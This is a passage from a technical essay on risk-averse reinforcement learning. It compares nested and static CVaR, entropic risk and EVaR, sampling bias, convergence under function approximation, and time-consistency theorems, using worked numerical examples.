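Now apply nested CVaR to the two-state example of Hau and colleagues, with α = 0.7 at both steps. In s1 the gamble a1 has a CVaR of 14.3 and a2 has a CVaR of 0, so the agent takes a1. State s2 is worth 10. Seen from the start, the agent will hold a value of 14.3 or 10 with equal probability. The worst 70% contains all of the tens and two fifths of the 14.3s:

(0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 14.3) / 0.7 = 11.2

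Plan a2 scores 2.86, so the gamble is optimal under the nested objective, with a value of 11.2. The static CVaR of the same plan at the same level is −7.14. If the designer had specified static CVaR, the evaluation gap would be 18.4.

In this case the nested agent takes more risk than the static one, despite the reputation of nested objectives for excessive caution. In the reweighting formula for static CVaR, an adversary can change the probabilities of complete episodes, as long as it multiplies none of them by more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43. It can remove the wins altogether and shift their probability to the losses and to s2. Under the nested measure, the limit applies separately at each step. In s1 the adversary can raise the probability of losing from 0.4 to at most 0.57, so the probability of winning is still at least 0.43. At the start it then shifts probability away from s1, because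 s2 now has the lower value. The loss of 50 ends up with a probability of 0.29 × 0.57, or about 0.16. Its true probability is 0.2, so the nested measure gives the worst outcome less weight than the plain average does.

Over long episodes, nesting can err just as far in the opposite direction. Suppose that an agent faces ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of losing 1, and that α = 0.1. The one-step CVaR is −1, so the nested value is −10, as if the agent were sure to lose every time, although the probability of ten losses is one in ten billion. The static CVaR, which applies the measure once to the total, is −2.85. If the designer applies the measure twice, to two blocks of five steps, the value is −3.81. The value of the same gambles at the same risk level therefore depends on how often the measure is applied, which in a robot could depend simply on how fast its controller runs.

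The nested value also depends on when the agent receives information. If a single draw decided the outcome of plan a1 without the agent first learning its state, the nested value would fall from 11.2 to −7.14, even though the distribution of returns would be the same. An auditor therefore cannot compute the nested value from recorded returns alone, even with 10,000 of them. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025) lists this difficulty of interpretation as the main drawback of dynamic measures, and consistency and a Bellman equation as their advantages.

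Coache and Jaimungal point out the clearest interpretation, which is that optimising a Markov coherent measure is equivalent to optimising a worst-case average when the probabilities may vary within a certain set. For nested CVaR, 11.2 is the lowest average return that plan a1 could have if the true probability of each transition could be up to 1.43 times the modelled one. This is useful to a designer who distrusts her model of each transition, but helps little if she wants to limit the losses in the worst 70% of episodes.

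Coache and Jaimungal use the wider class of convex risk measures, under which doubling a position need not double its risk. The adversary then incurs a penalty for distorting the probabilities, and the penalty may rise with the size of the distortion.

### Why a few samples make the agent too optimistic

So far the agent has known the transition probabilities. A learning agent has to estimate one-step risk from the successor states it observes, and its CVaR estimate is too high on average.

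For action a1 in s1 at α = 0.4, the worst 40% of outcomes are exactly the losses, so the true CVaR is −50. Suppose the program draws many batches of N outcomes, computes the CVaR of each batch and averages the results.

| Outcomes per batch | Average estimate of CVaR at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | −6.8 |
| 5 | −18.9 |
| 10 | −27.4 |
| 100 | −42.7 |
| Exact value | −50 |

With one outcome per batch, each batch's CVaR is the outcome itself, so the average over batches is the ordinary mean, 40. Action a2 is worth 0, so the agent gambles. It would still gamble with two outcomes per batch.

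The estimate is never too low on average, in this example or in general. For any fixed threshold z, the score in the threshold formula is correct on average over batches. But the program picks the z that scores highest on each batch, and the average of those highest scores can never be lower than the highest average score. A lucky batch with no losses makes an action look safe, and no equally large error in the other direction offsets this. In this example the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many samples.

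Standard Q-learning, which learns a value Q(s, a) for each state and action, uses one observed successor per update. Applying CVaR to that single observation leaves the update unchanged, because the CVaR of one value is the value itself. Training still converges, but the agent optimises the average return. With small batches of successors, the values of later states are already too high when the agent uses them to update earlier ones, and each step adds its own error.

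### Drawing more successors, or fixing the threshold first

The direct remedy is nested simulation, which Coache and Jaimungal use. Their algorithm is an actor-critic method, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates values. It runs complete episodes and, at every state visited, simulates a batch of extra transitions to estimate the one-step risk. They apply it to statistical arbitrage, option hedging and a robot that avoids obstacles. The extra transitions add a lot of computation, since 10,000 episodes of ten steps contain 100,000 transitions, and simulating a hundred extra successors at each state adds ten million more. Coache and colleagues object that in many applications nobody can generate those successors. For example, a doctor cannot return a patient to last week's condition and try the treatment again a hundred times.

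A second remedy keeps the single sample and fixes the threshold before the program sees it. Ruszczyński and Zhang describe this device for CVaR, treating the threshold as part of the action. In terms of rewards, with next-step value X, the agent learns the average of

z − (z − X)₊/α

for each threshold z, and maximises over z only after averaging. In s1 at α = 0.4, with z = 100, a win gives 100 and a loss gives 100 − 150/0.4 = −275. The average is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−275) = −50, which is correct. The price is a continuous addition to the action and much noisier targets, since the two values are now 375 apart instead of 150. The noise grows as 1/α, so the most cautious agents need the most data. *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) belongs to a related line of work, which Cheng and colleagues describe as Q-learning that estimates a minimax function for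 the risk by stochastic approximation, meaning many small corrections from successive samples.

### Learning risk by minimising a score

Coache and colleagues avoid extra transitions by treating risk estimation as a prediction problem. A statistic is elicitable if it is the unique forecast that minimises the average of some penalty, called a scoring function. The mean is elicitable because it minimises the average squared error, so an ordinary learner can estimate it from one successor at a time. A single network learns from observations scattered across many states, so it doesn't need many observations of the same state.

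CVaR has such a score only jointly with the quantile. Given the quantile q, CVaR is the average of q − (q − X)₊/α, which a network can learn by minimising squared error. Coache and colleagues train networks this way, with scoring functions for CVaR and other spectral measures, using only full episodes. The same functions can also test a trained agent's risk forecasts. The true quantile maximises the threshold formula, so a wrong q lowers the average and makes the agent too pessimistic. Small batches make it too optimistic.

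Coache and colleagues prove that sufficiently large networks can approximate the dynamic risk to any accuracy. The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. They compare the method with nested simulation on statistical arbitrage and apply it to portfolio allocation with simulated and real data.

Delage instead replaces the risk measure with an expectile, which is elicitable by itself. An expectile is the point at which shortfalls and surpluses balance when each unit of shortfall counts k times as much as a unit of surplus. For the gamble in s1 and k = 3, that point is 0, because 3 × 0.4 × 50 = 0.6 × 100. An agent with k above 3 therefore refuses the gamble. Delage cites a theorem by Bellini and Bignozzi that risk-averse expectiles, including the mean as the limiting case k = 1, are the only elicitable coherent measures.

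The learning rule differs from ordinary Q-learning only slightly. The agent moves its estimate towards each new observation, but takes a step k times as large when the observation is worse than the estimate. Delage presents a theorem that, with a table of values, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal nested values, under the usual Q-learning conditions on exploration and step sizes. This is the simplest method described here that has a convergence guarantee when learning from single samples. But the designer has to express caution as a ratio between the weights on shortfalls and surpluses, and a regulator's limit on the worst 5% of outcomes doesn't translate into such a ratio.

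Delage and Wang study the average risk per step in tasks that never end. Their single-sample rule converges in experiments, but this has not yet been proved. They do prove convergence for a version that uses a simulator and an unbiased estimate of one-step risk. The proof requires a state to which the process can return from anywhere, and a risk measure that responds at least slightly to every improvement in outcomes. Pure CVaR fails the second condition, but a mixture of CVaR and the mean satisfies it.

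### Averaging the risk of each reward

Yu and Shen adapt a simpler objective, the expected conditional risk measure. It applies the one-step measure to each reward separately and then averages over the states from which the agent might face it:

r₁ + γσ(r₂) + γ² E[ σ(r₃ | s₂) ] + γ³ E[ σ(r₄ | s₂, s₃) ] + …

For σ they use (1 − λ) times the mean plus λ times CVaR. They rewrite the sum in nested form and prove that it is time consistent. They also show that an agent can optimise it with standard risk-neutral methods if it chooses a threshold η′ for the next reward along with each action, and if the reward r becomes

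(1 − λ)r − (λ/α)(η − r)₊ + γλη′,

where η is the threshold chosen one step earlier. The agent therefore does carry a threshold forward, but only for one step. Because everything else in the update is an average, the usual argument shows that it is a contraction with factor γ.

In the two-state example with λ = 1 and α = 0.7, plan a1 is worth 0.5 × 14.3 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.1, and the agent again gambles. The drawback is greater when one event has lasting consequences, because Yu and Shen's measure with λ = 1 penalises risk in the next reward but is risk-neutral about the event's effect on later rewards. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the agent enters a state with a reward of 10 at each of the next ten steps or one with a reward of −10 at each step. At α = 0.5 and without discounting, both static and nested CVaR are −100. Under Yu and Shen's measure, the first reward counts as −10. The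 other nine are certain once the agent knows its state, so they count at their average over the two states, which is 0, and the total is −10.

Yu and Shen tested deep Q-learning on two small problems with α = 0.05, averaging over ten runs. In the first, the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 4 and one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. The risk-neutral agent tended to choose the volatile reward, and the agents with λ of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 the steady one. For normally distributed rewards, the steady one is better whenever λ exceeds about 0.06, which all four of these values do. The experiment therefore confirms that the algorithm responds to risk, but it cannot show whether the algorithm finds the right trade-off at a given λ.

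In the second problem, a random walk starts midway between two exits. The left exit gives an average reward of 7.28 with a long tail of bad outcomes, and the right exit gives 5.5 with little variation. The risk-averse agents tended to go right. The risk-neutral agent should have gone left but wavered between the two directions, so it had not learned its objective well. Comparing the risk-averse agents with it is therefore weak evidence for the method.

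### Making the sampling error part of the objective

Ruszczyński and Zhang remove the sampling bias by redefining the one-step risk measure. They fix a small batch size N and define the measure as the average estimate over batches of that size. This "mini-batch" measure is coherent, and any batch of N successors gives an unbiased estimate of it.

The expected worst of N outcomes is a convenient case. With N = 2, the gamble in s1 scores 0.36 × 100 − 0.64 × 50 = 4, which is also the estimate for two outcomes in the table above. This is the exact mini-batch value, although it is wrong by 54 as an estimate of CVaR at α = 0.4. The specified and solved objectives now agree because the designer has changed the specification. The new objective is only mildly risk-averse, since a batch of two can at most double the weight of any outcome, and this agent takes the gamble.

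To handle large problems, Ruszczyński and Zhang assume that a small number d of unknown risk measures, which they call patterns, is enough to describe every transition:

risk of V after action a in state s = Σⱼ φⱼ(s, a) ρⱼ(V)

The designer supplies the features φⱼ, which are non-negative and sum to 1. The value of each action is then a linear function of the features, and the algorithm can fit the coefficients by regression. If there is one feature for every state-action pair, the description is exact, but the algorithm has to fit as many coefficients as there are pairs.

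They bound the total regret, the cumulative loss in nested value over K episodes of H steps compared with the optimal policy. For N of 2 or more, it grows at most as

d^(3/2) · H · N^(H−1) · √K,

apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore goes to zero, but the factor N^(H−1) is 128 for two successors and eight steps, and over half a million for twenty steps. It appears because a one-step measure of this kind can magnify an average error up to N times, and the next step back can magnify it again. Mixing in the mean lowers the magnification: with equal weights and N = 2 it is at most 1.5 per step. Some exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable in general, since earlier work had proved a lower bound of that form for the entropic risk measure.

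In the experiments, the risk-averse agent gives half the weight to the mean of two outcomes and half to the worse of the two. In the assignment task, eight jobs arrive one at a time and the agent matches each to one of the remaining workers. In the bandit task, it divides capital among five options with unknown payoffs over eight stages. The algorithms trained for 5,000 episodes, and the assignment results come from 10,000 test episodes.

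| Task | Risk-neutral: mean | Risk-neutral: standard deviation | Risk-averse: mean | Risk-averse: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, fixed payoffs | 2.449 | 0.608 | 2.432 | 0.585 |
| Assignment, random payoffs | 2.452 | 0.882 | 2.427 | 0.871 |
| Bandit, eight stages | 13.01 | 2.41 | 12.96 | 2.34 |

The risk-averse agents have a slightly worse mean and a slightly narrower spread. With random payoffs in the assignment task, the spread is only about 1% narrower, which could be sampling noise. Ruszczyński and Zhang attribute the small differences to the task, in which risk is hard to control. The table reports standard deviations, not the nested value that the agents maximise, so it shows that their behaviour changed in the expected direction but not how close they came to their own objective. A separate risk-neutral run, for which the exact optimum is known, came within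 0.1% of it.

For the assignment task with fixed payoffs, they also derive the optimal risk-averse policy exactly. It is the policy of a risk-neutral agent that underestimates the value of future jobs. When job values are uniform between 0 and 1, the risk-averse agent acts as if the median job were worth 0.38 instead of 0.5. An observer therefore cannot tell from the agent's choices alone whether it is risk-averse or pessimistic about future jobs.

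In a four-stage version of the bandit task, the risk-averse agent sometimes also had the higher mean. Ruszczyński and Zhang suggest that their features describe the problem crudely and that risk aversion protects the agent against errors in the model. This fits the view of nested risk as a defence against wrong probabilities. The advantage shrank with more stages.

### When function approximation breaks the contraction

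The contraction argument assumes that the algorithm can store any value function. A linear model or a neural network can represent only some of them, so after each update the algorithm substitutes the closest function the model can represent. With nested CVaR, this step, called projection, can make an otherwise convergent procedure diverge.

In a small example, two states, A and B, always give a reward of 0, so the true value of both is 0. Whatever the current state, the next one is A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. The program uses one number, w, to estimate the values as 3w in A and w in B, so w = 0 is exactly right. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the program starts from a slightly pessimistic guess, w = −1.

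The estimates are −3 in A and −1 in B. The worst tenth of successors is A, so the one-step CVaR is −3 in both states, and the discounted target is −2.7 in both. Least squares, with the states weighted by how often they occur, gives

w = −2.7 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1) = −1.8.

The next rounds give −3.24 and −5.83, and the estimates keep falling without limit. If the program uses the ordinary average instead of CVaR, the first round gives −0.72 and the error shrinks to zero. The error also shrinks to zero under CVaR if the first guess is too optimistic. Only pessimistic errors grow, because CVaR concentrates on the state whose value the program underestimates most.

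The cause is that the risk-averse update shrinks the largest error over all states, whereas least squares controls the average squared error and may increase the largest. For a fixed policy, with the ordinary average in place of CVaR, the update also shrinks the average squared error if states are weighted by how often the policy visits them in the long run. CVaR can put 1/α times the normal weight on states with large errors, so the bound on the factor by which an update multiplies the root-mean-square error rises from γ to γ/√α. This is below 1 only if α exceeds γ², which is 0.81 when γ = 0.9. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the example above converges for any α above 0.3. But at the levels designers usually want, such as 0.05 or 0.1, this argument does not guarantee convergence.

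Approximation is safe when every estimate is a weighted average of values stored at other states, as in a table that groups similar states together, because the projection then cannot increase the largest error and the factor remains γ. With a fixed deadline, an algorithm can also work backwards once instead of iterating to convergence. Ruszczyński and Zhang do this, and the magnification then appears in the factor N^(H−1).

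Temporal-difference learning can have this problem because it repeatedly adjusts a value estimate towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Köse and Ruszczyński developed a version for Markov risk measures with linear features and, according to Ruszczyński and Zhang, proved that it converges when evaluating a fixed policy. Any such guarantee holds only under conditions that exclude cases like the two-state one above, such as a limit on the discount factor or on the degree of caution. The method replaces the sampled next value with a risk-adjusted one, so it needs a reliable estimate of one-step risk.

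Cheng and colleagues handle the problem by assumption. Their network learns the average amount by which the cost to come exceeds each threshold, and a second step computes values from these averages. They assume that the network fits every state, action and threshold to within ε_net. If b is the smallest risk level in the measure, c the largest possible cost, ε_data the sampling tolerance and ε_val the error of the second step, the error after n rounds is, with high probability, at most

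γⁿ × (initial error) + c·ε_data / (b(1 − γ)²) + (ε_net/b + ε_val) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the bound multiplies the network's error by 100 and the term c·ε_data by 1,000. A uniformly good fit is a strong assumption, because least-squares training controls only the average error. Cheng and colleagues also warn that an equation written only in terms of the network's quantities may not be a contraction, even before any projection.

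They tested the method on ten randomly generated problems with four states and four actions, using 10,000 observed steps in each, and compared the learned values with a brute-force solution. The discount factor γ was 0.3, so rewards more than a few steps away hardly mattered, and 1/(1 − γ) was only 1.4, compared with 100 at γ = 0.99.

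## Using only objectives that never conflict over time

Static CVaR commits the agent to a plan that it may later reject, and nested CVaR can't be computed from recorded returns alone. Supporters of a third position want to avoid both problems by finding a risk measure that gives the same value whether the designer applies it once to the whole return or again at every step. With such a measure, the agent can plan backwards and keep its plan, and an auditor can check the result from the returns alone.

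The average has this property but ignores risk. The entropic risk measure also has it, and there are very few other candidates.

### The entropic risk measure

For rewards, with β > 0 as the strength of aversion, the measure is

ERM_β[X] = −(1/β) log E[ e^(−βX) ].

The formula turns each return X into e^(−βX), which grows quickly as the return gets worse. It then averages the results and converts the average back into units of reward. This gives a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values as highly as the gamble. It approaches the mean as β goes to zero and the worst possible outcome as β grows. For normally distributed returns, it equals the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

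The tower property takes two lines to prove. Let Y = ERM_β[X | S] be the score once the agent knows the next state S, so that e^(−βY) = E[e^(−βX) | S] by definition. Then

ERM_β[Y] = −(1/β) log E[ E[ e^(−βX) | S ] ] = −(1/β) log E[ e^(−βX) ] = ERM_β[X].

The proof is the ordinary tower property applied to exponentials of returns. Without discounting, it gives a Bellman equation:

V_t(s) = max over a of −(1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) e^(−β(r + V_{t+1}(s′)))

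The agent doesn't need to track its running reward. Any reward c it has already collected multiplies e^(−βX) by the same factor, e^(−βc), for every option, so their ranking doesn't change.

In the two-state example, the scores are:

| β | a1 in s1 | a2 in s1 | Plan a1 at the start | Plan a2 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.8 | 0 | 11.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.05 | −31.7 | 0 | −20.2 | 4.4 |

The agent plans to gamble at β = 0.01 and to decline at β = 0.05, and it follows its plan in both cases. Its choice switches at β ≈ 0.0156 both at the start and in s1, because state s2 adds the same term to the average of exponentials under either plan. Under CVaR, the agent switched at α = 0.6 in s1 but at α = 0.78 at the start.

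The value also doesn't depend on how often the designer applies the measure. In the earlier example of ten independent 10% chances of losing 1, the entropic measure at β = 1 gives −1.59 whether the designer applies it once, twice or ten times, whereas the CVaR score changed each time.

### Why there are so few alternatives

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that a designer who wants both properties has almost no other choice. They consider measures under which better outcomes never lower the score and a sure bonus raises it by the same amount, and they add three requirements:

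- *Law invariance*: two returns with the same distribution have the same score at the start.
- *Time consistency*: scoring the later scores gives the score at the start.
- *Relevance*: a possible loss, however small or unlikely, lowers the score of an otherwise certain zero.

Only the entropic measures, including the mean and the worst case as limits, meet all of these conditions. Negative values of β also qualify, but they describe a risk-seeking agent. Among these measures, only the mean and the worst case are coherent. CVaR at a level strictly between 0 and 1 is coherent and law-invariant, so it cannot be time-consistent in general.

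Kupper and Schachermayer's proof builds gambles from small coin tosses. Each toss wins or loses ε, plus a sure amount that brings its score to zero. By law invariance, this amount is the same at every step. They choose β so that the entropic measure also gives the toss a score of zero. In a random walk made of these tosses, time consistency then implies that, under both measures, the score of the final position equals the walk's current position. They show that stopping the walk at suitable moments can approximate any bounded distribution, so as ε shrinks, the two measures must agree on all bounded distributions.

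The theorem assumes fresh, continuous randomness at every step, so it concerns measures that must work in every decision problem. The conflict may never appear in a particular problem, just as the two-state example produces no reversal at α = 0.5. The original proof also used infinitely many steps, but Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) show in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that two are enough.

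Beiglböck and colleagues also identify law invariance as the requirement that a supporter of nested objectives would reject, because it ignores when the agent learns the outcome. Two payments with the same odds must score the same, even if a draw at step one decides one and a draw at step two decides the other. Beiglböck and colleagues replace law invariance with a weaker condition, under which two payments must score the same only if information about them also arrives in the same way. Under a continuity assumption, the relevant and time-consistent measures that satisfy this condition are exactly those that apply a law-invariant measure at each step, including nested CVaR.

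The theorem therefore doesn't show that using nested CVaR is a mistake. Nested CVaR depends on when information arrives, which is a serious drawback for a regulator who sees only completed episodes, but less so for a trader who can act on early news.

### What a backward pass can optimise

A designer may care less about consistency than about whether the standard algorithm, dynamic programming, works. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which objectives it can optimise exactly in problems with a fixed deadline and no discounting. They let the algorithm store the full distribution of returns in each state. At each step, it picks the action whose distribution scores best on the objective and passes that distribution back to the preceding step.

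For this to find the best policy in every problem, the objective needs two properties. *Independence* means that if one distribution ranks above another, it still does after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. *Translation* means that adding a constant to both distributions doesn't reverse their order.

CVaR does not satisfy independence, as the reversal in the two-state example shows. The expected shortfall below a fixed threshold satisfies independence but violates translation, because which action is better can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected.

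Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any continuous objective with the independence property ranks distributions by the average of some utility function. Marthe and colleagues prove that also requiring the translation property leaves only linear and exponential utilities, which correspond to the mean and the entropic family. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not apply to quantiles, which are not continuous in the required sense, but quantiles are ruled out anyway because they fail independence. Storing whole distributions therefore doesn't enlarge the set of objectives that a backward pass can optimise exactly. This limit does not apply to state augmentation, as used in the static methods, because it changes the decision problem.

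### Discounting makes the aversion fade

The entropic measure does not scale with the stakes. Multiplying all returns by a constant c changes the effective aversion as well:

ERM_β[cX] = c · ERM_{cβ}[X]

With a discount factor γ, everything from step t onwards enters the return multiplied by γ^t. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, use this identity to derive the correct recursion:

V_t(s) = max over a of ERM_{βγ^t}[ r + γV_{t+1}(s′) ]

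Risk aversion at step t is βγ^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. An optimal policy does not need to randomise or track the reward accumulated so far, but it may depend on the time step even when the horizon is infinite.

Suppose β = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, and the agent meets the choice in s1 at different times. It declines the gamble up to step 11 and accepts it from step 12 on, when βγ^t falls below 0.0156. The agent planned this change from the start, so it is not a reversal. Whether the change is sensible depends on the reason for discounting. If γ reflects a real loss of value over time, a loss of 50 at step 12 is equivalent to a loss of about 14 at the start, so less caution is appropriate. If a programmer added γ only to make training converge, the agent has no such reason to become bolder.

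An agent trained with β fixed at every step still declines the gamble at step 12, but it optimises a nested entropic measure instead of the entropic risk of the discounted return. The nested measure is time consistent, and the two objectives are equal only if the program lowers β on schedule or uses no discounting.

The schedule makes the infinite-horizon problem harder to store, but *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) shows that its method can still approximate an optimal policy in polynomial time.

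### Exponential weights and rare losses

The entropic measure seems easy to learn from experience at first. Marthe and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning, due to Borkar, in which the agent keeps a running average of e^(−βQ) instead of Q. Because this is an ordinary average, each update needs only one observed successor, with no batches or threshold.

That average is hard to estimate from samples because a rare loss can add a very large number to it. Suppose a policy returns 0 except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 300, and let β = 0.05. The loss enters the average as e^15, about 3.3 million, and the true score is −116. If learners train on 1,000 episodes each, about 90% will have no episode with the loss and will estimate a score of 0. A learner with one such episode will estimate −162. By comparison, the CVaR of this policy at α = 0.05 is −0.6.

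Marthe and colleagues give a general error bound for programs that approximate the distribution of returns. The error in the resulting score is at most the error in the distribution times a sensitivity constant. For CVaR this constant depends only on α (it is 10 at α = 0.1), but for the exponential utility it grows exponentially with the range of returns.

Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty entirely. For the nested version with fixed β, *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) shows that the number of samples must grow at least exponentially with |β|/(1 − γ), even if the learner can choose which transitions to sample. At γ = 0.99, this ratio is 100|β|.

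### What β means

Unlike the risk level in CVaR, where 0.05 means the worst 5% of outcomes, β does not correspond to a fraction of outcomes, and its meaning depends on the units of reward. If a programmer doubles every reward in the two-state example, CVaR doubles too. But if β stays at 0.01, the gamble's score in s1 falls from 12.8 to −15.6, so the agent now declines it.

Some dependence on the stakes is reasonable, since a person may accept a small bet and refuse the same bet at a thousand times the size. But programmers often multiply rewards by a constant to stabilise training. Unless they divide β by the same constant, they change the specified objective without noticing.

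### Searching over β to optimise EVaR

Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, restores a familiar risk level. At level α it is

EVaR_α[X] = sup over β > 0 of ( ERM_β[X] + (log α)/β ).

The second term is negative and penalises small values of β. EVaR is coherent, so it scales with the rewards. It is never higher than CVaR at the same α, so it can serve as a cautious estimate of CVaR.

A designer can optimise EVaR in the same way as static CVaR, with β in place of the threshold. For each β on a grid, a backward pass finds the best entropic policy and adds (log α)/β to its value. The designer keeps the β with the highest total. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) points out that, for discounted problems, an optimal policy needs only the state and the time step, not the history, which is an advantage over static CVaR and VaR. The search over β differs from a recursion over changing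 EVaR levels, which Hau and colleagues showed to be wrong in the paper that introduced the two-state example.

At α = 0.9, the search in that example gives:

| β | Better plan | Entropic value | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | a1 | 17.9 | −21.1 | −3.2 |
| 0.009 | a1 | 12.6 | −11.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | a2 | 4.8 | −5.3 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | a2 | 4.4 | −2.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | a2 | 3.8 | −1.1 | 2.7 |
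| 0.2 | a2 | 2.8 | −0.5 | 2.3 |

Because there are two peaks, a search that only climbs could stop at the wrong plan. A fine grid avoids this but requires a full backward pass for every point. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) reduces this computation by using the fact that neighbouring values of β tend to share an optimal policy. Here two policies cover every β, and the optimal policy changes only once, at β = 0.0156.

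More seriously, the original conflict returns. EVaR at α = 0.9 favours a2 at the start, by 2.7 to 0.9, but if the agent applies it again in s1, the gamble scores 5.8 against 0. The agent keeps to a2 only because it carries β = 0.1 forward from the start. Its policy is therefore precommitted, like a static CVaR policy that carries a threshold forward.

EVaR is also an imperfect substitute for CVaR. At α = 0.9, optimising EVaR selects plan a2, which has a CVaR of 4.4, over plan a1, which has a CVaR of 16.7. The reported EVaR of 2.7 is a safe lower bound on a2's CVaR, but a designer who wanted to optimise CVaR would need a1.

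### Expected utility of the total return

The entropic family is this small partly because Kupper and Schachermayer require a sure bonus to raise the score by exactly its own amount. They also prove a theorem without that requirement. Under conditions of continuity and strict monotonicity, the law-invariant and time-consistent measures are then the certainty equivalents

c(X) = u⁻¹( E[u(X)] )

for any continuous, strictly increasing utility function u. The two-line proof above works for all of them, with u in place of the exponential.

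This freedom requires X to remain the *total* return at every step, including what the agent has already collected. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility reaches s1. If it has already collected 60, it declines the gamble, because losing would leave it with 10, but if it has collected 100, it accepts. Both choices belong to one consistent plan, yet an agent that looked only at future rewards could not tell the two cases apart. With discounting, the state must include the same two extra numbers that Moghimi and Ku use for spectral measures.

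Static CVaR has the same structure once the planner fixes its threshold. An agent that minimises the expected shortfall below that threshold never has a reason to leave its plan.

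## Whether the first plan or the later evaluation should count

In the two-state example at α = 0.7, the static agent keeps to a2 and the nested agent gambles. Both calculate correctly, but they differ on which evaluation should count, the one made before the episode or the one made partway through with more information.

Economists studied this problem in people before it was studied in programs. In 1955 Robert Strotz asked how a person should plan today if she knows that she will want something else tomorrow. Her preferences changed because of how she discounted the future, not because of her attitude to risk, but the kinds of planner that Strotz and his successors distinguished apply directly to risk-averse agents.

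### Three agents and the price of an option

A *precommitted* agent picks the best plan at the start and binds itself to it. A *naive* agent starts with the same plan but optimises again at every step, each time expecting to follow its newest plan to the end. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will choose later, treats those choices as fixed, and picks the best current action given them.

Here are all three on the two-state example at α = 0.7, with the nested agent for comparison.

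| Agent | Plan at the start | Action in s1 | Value expected at the start | Static CVaR of what it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | a2 | a2 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Naive | a2 | a1 | 2.86 | −7.14 |
| Sophisticated | a1 | a1 | −7.14 | −7.14 |
| Nested | a1 | a1 | 11.2 | −7.14 |

The sophisticated agent foresees what it will do at s1, but it does no better than the naive one because it has no decision to make before then. Suppose someone offers, at the start, to remove a1 for a fee. Without a1, the agent must take a2, which is worth 2.86. With a1 available, the sophisticated agent foresees a value of −7.14. A sure payment lowers CVaR by its own amount, so this agent will pay up to 10 units to have a1 removed. The naive agent will pay nothing, because it wrongly believes that it will take a2 anyway.

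The removal has to be permanent, because once in s1 the same agent would pay up to 14.3 to get a1 back. A sophisticated agent won't pay to remove a1 if it foresees a cheap way to restore it. A contract that fines the agent 15 for gambling works just as well. The agent takes a2 and never pays the fine, so the contract costs nothing.

Under the nested objective, the problem has a value of 11.2 with a1 and 2.86 without it, so removing a1 lowers the value by about 8.4. Removing an action can never raise the value under a nested objective, though it can under static CVaR with later re-optimisation.

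### Whose outcomes the measure describes

The case for the first evaluation rests on the claim that people bear total outcomes. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients under one protocol, and each patient's prospects match the two-state example. About 5,000 reach s1. If the protocol is to gamble there, about 2,000 patients end at −50, and the worst-off 7,000 average −7.14. If the protocol is to take a2, the worst-off 7,000 average 2.86. The hospital learns nothing important when a particular patient reaches s1, because it already knew that about half would.

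Once the patient reaches s1, she knows that the modest, safe results of patients in s2 are no longer possible for her. If she applies the hospital's standard to her remaining prospects, she asks for the gamble. She may also have the right to refuse the protocol. The hospital and the patient can agree on every probability and on α and still disagree about a1, so a designer has to decide whether to apply the risk measure to a population of episodes or to the prospects of somebody inside one.

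Coache and colleagues make a different objection, that a static measure ignores when costs arise during an episode. Timing matters to a fund that could go bankrupt in March despite a good December. But nesting alone doesn't solve this problem. A guaranteed loss of 100 followed by a guaranteed gain of 95 is worth −5 under both static CVaR and undiscounted nested CVaR, because nested measures respond to uncertainty that resolves at each step, not to interim losses themselves. Whichever objective she uses, a designer concerned about interim losses has to include them in the rewards, for instance through a penalty for falling below a required balance.

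Supporters of the static objective also object that nobody needs the quantity nested risk measures, since 11.2 is not the average of any group of episodes. The best reply is that a trader who may have to sell her position on any day does need it. This defends nested risk as a pricing rule, but the defence is weaker where nobody can sell the position, as with a course of treatment.

### Whether anything will re-plan

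Supporters of nested objectives object to precommitment because an agent that rejects its own plan needs someone or something to enforce it. The objection is serious for people, because resolve fails and commitment devices cost money. But once a program has been trained, its static policy is a fixed rule that never re-plans, so it follows the plan without enforcement.

Time inconsistency becomes a problem again as soon as any part of the system replans. Many controllers replan at every step from their current state, some programs keep learning after deployment, and a human operator may be able to override the policy and may consider only future outcomes. If any of these applies CVaR at level 0.7 on reaching s1, the whole system becomes a naive agent, so its designer expects 2.86 but gets −7.14.

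Passing the remaining threshold to the new planner prevents this, because a planner that minimises the shortfall below that threshold still chooses a2 in s1. The enforcement objection is therefore strongest when the later planner is a person, or a separate program that can't be made to use the threshold.

### A risk level that changes along the way

Some defenders of static CVaR say that the first plan and the later evaluation do not conflict, so no enforcement is needed. They can cite Godin's theorem, mentioned in the first section, which reconciles static CVaR with a later CVaR whose level varies. On this reading, the agent has one coherent attitude to risk, which includes a rule for adjusting its caution in response to events.

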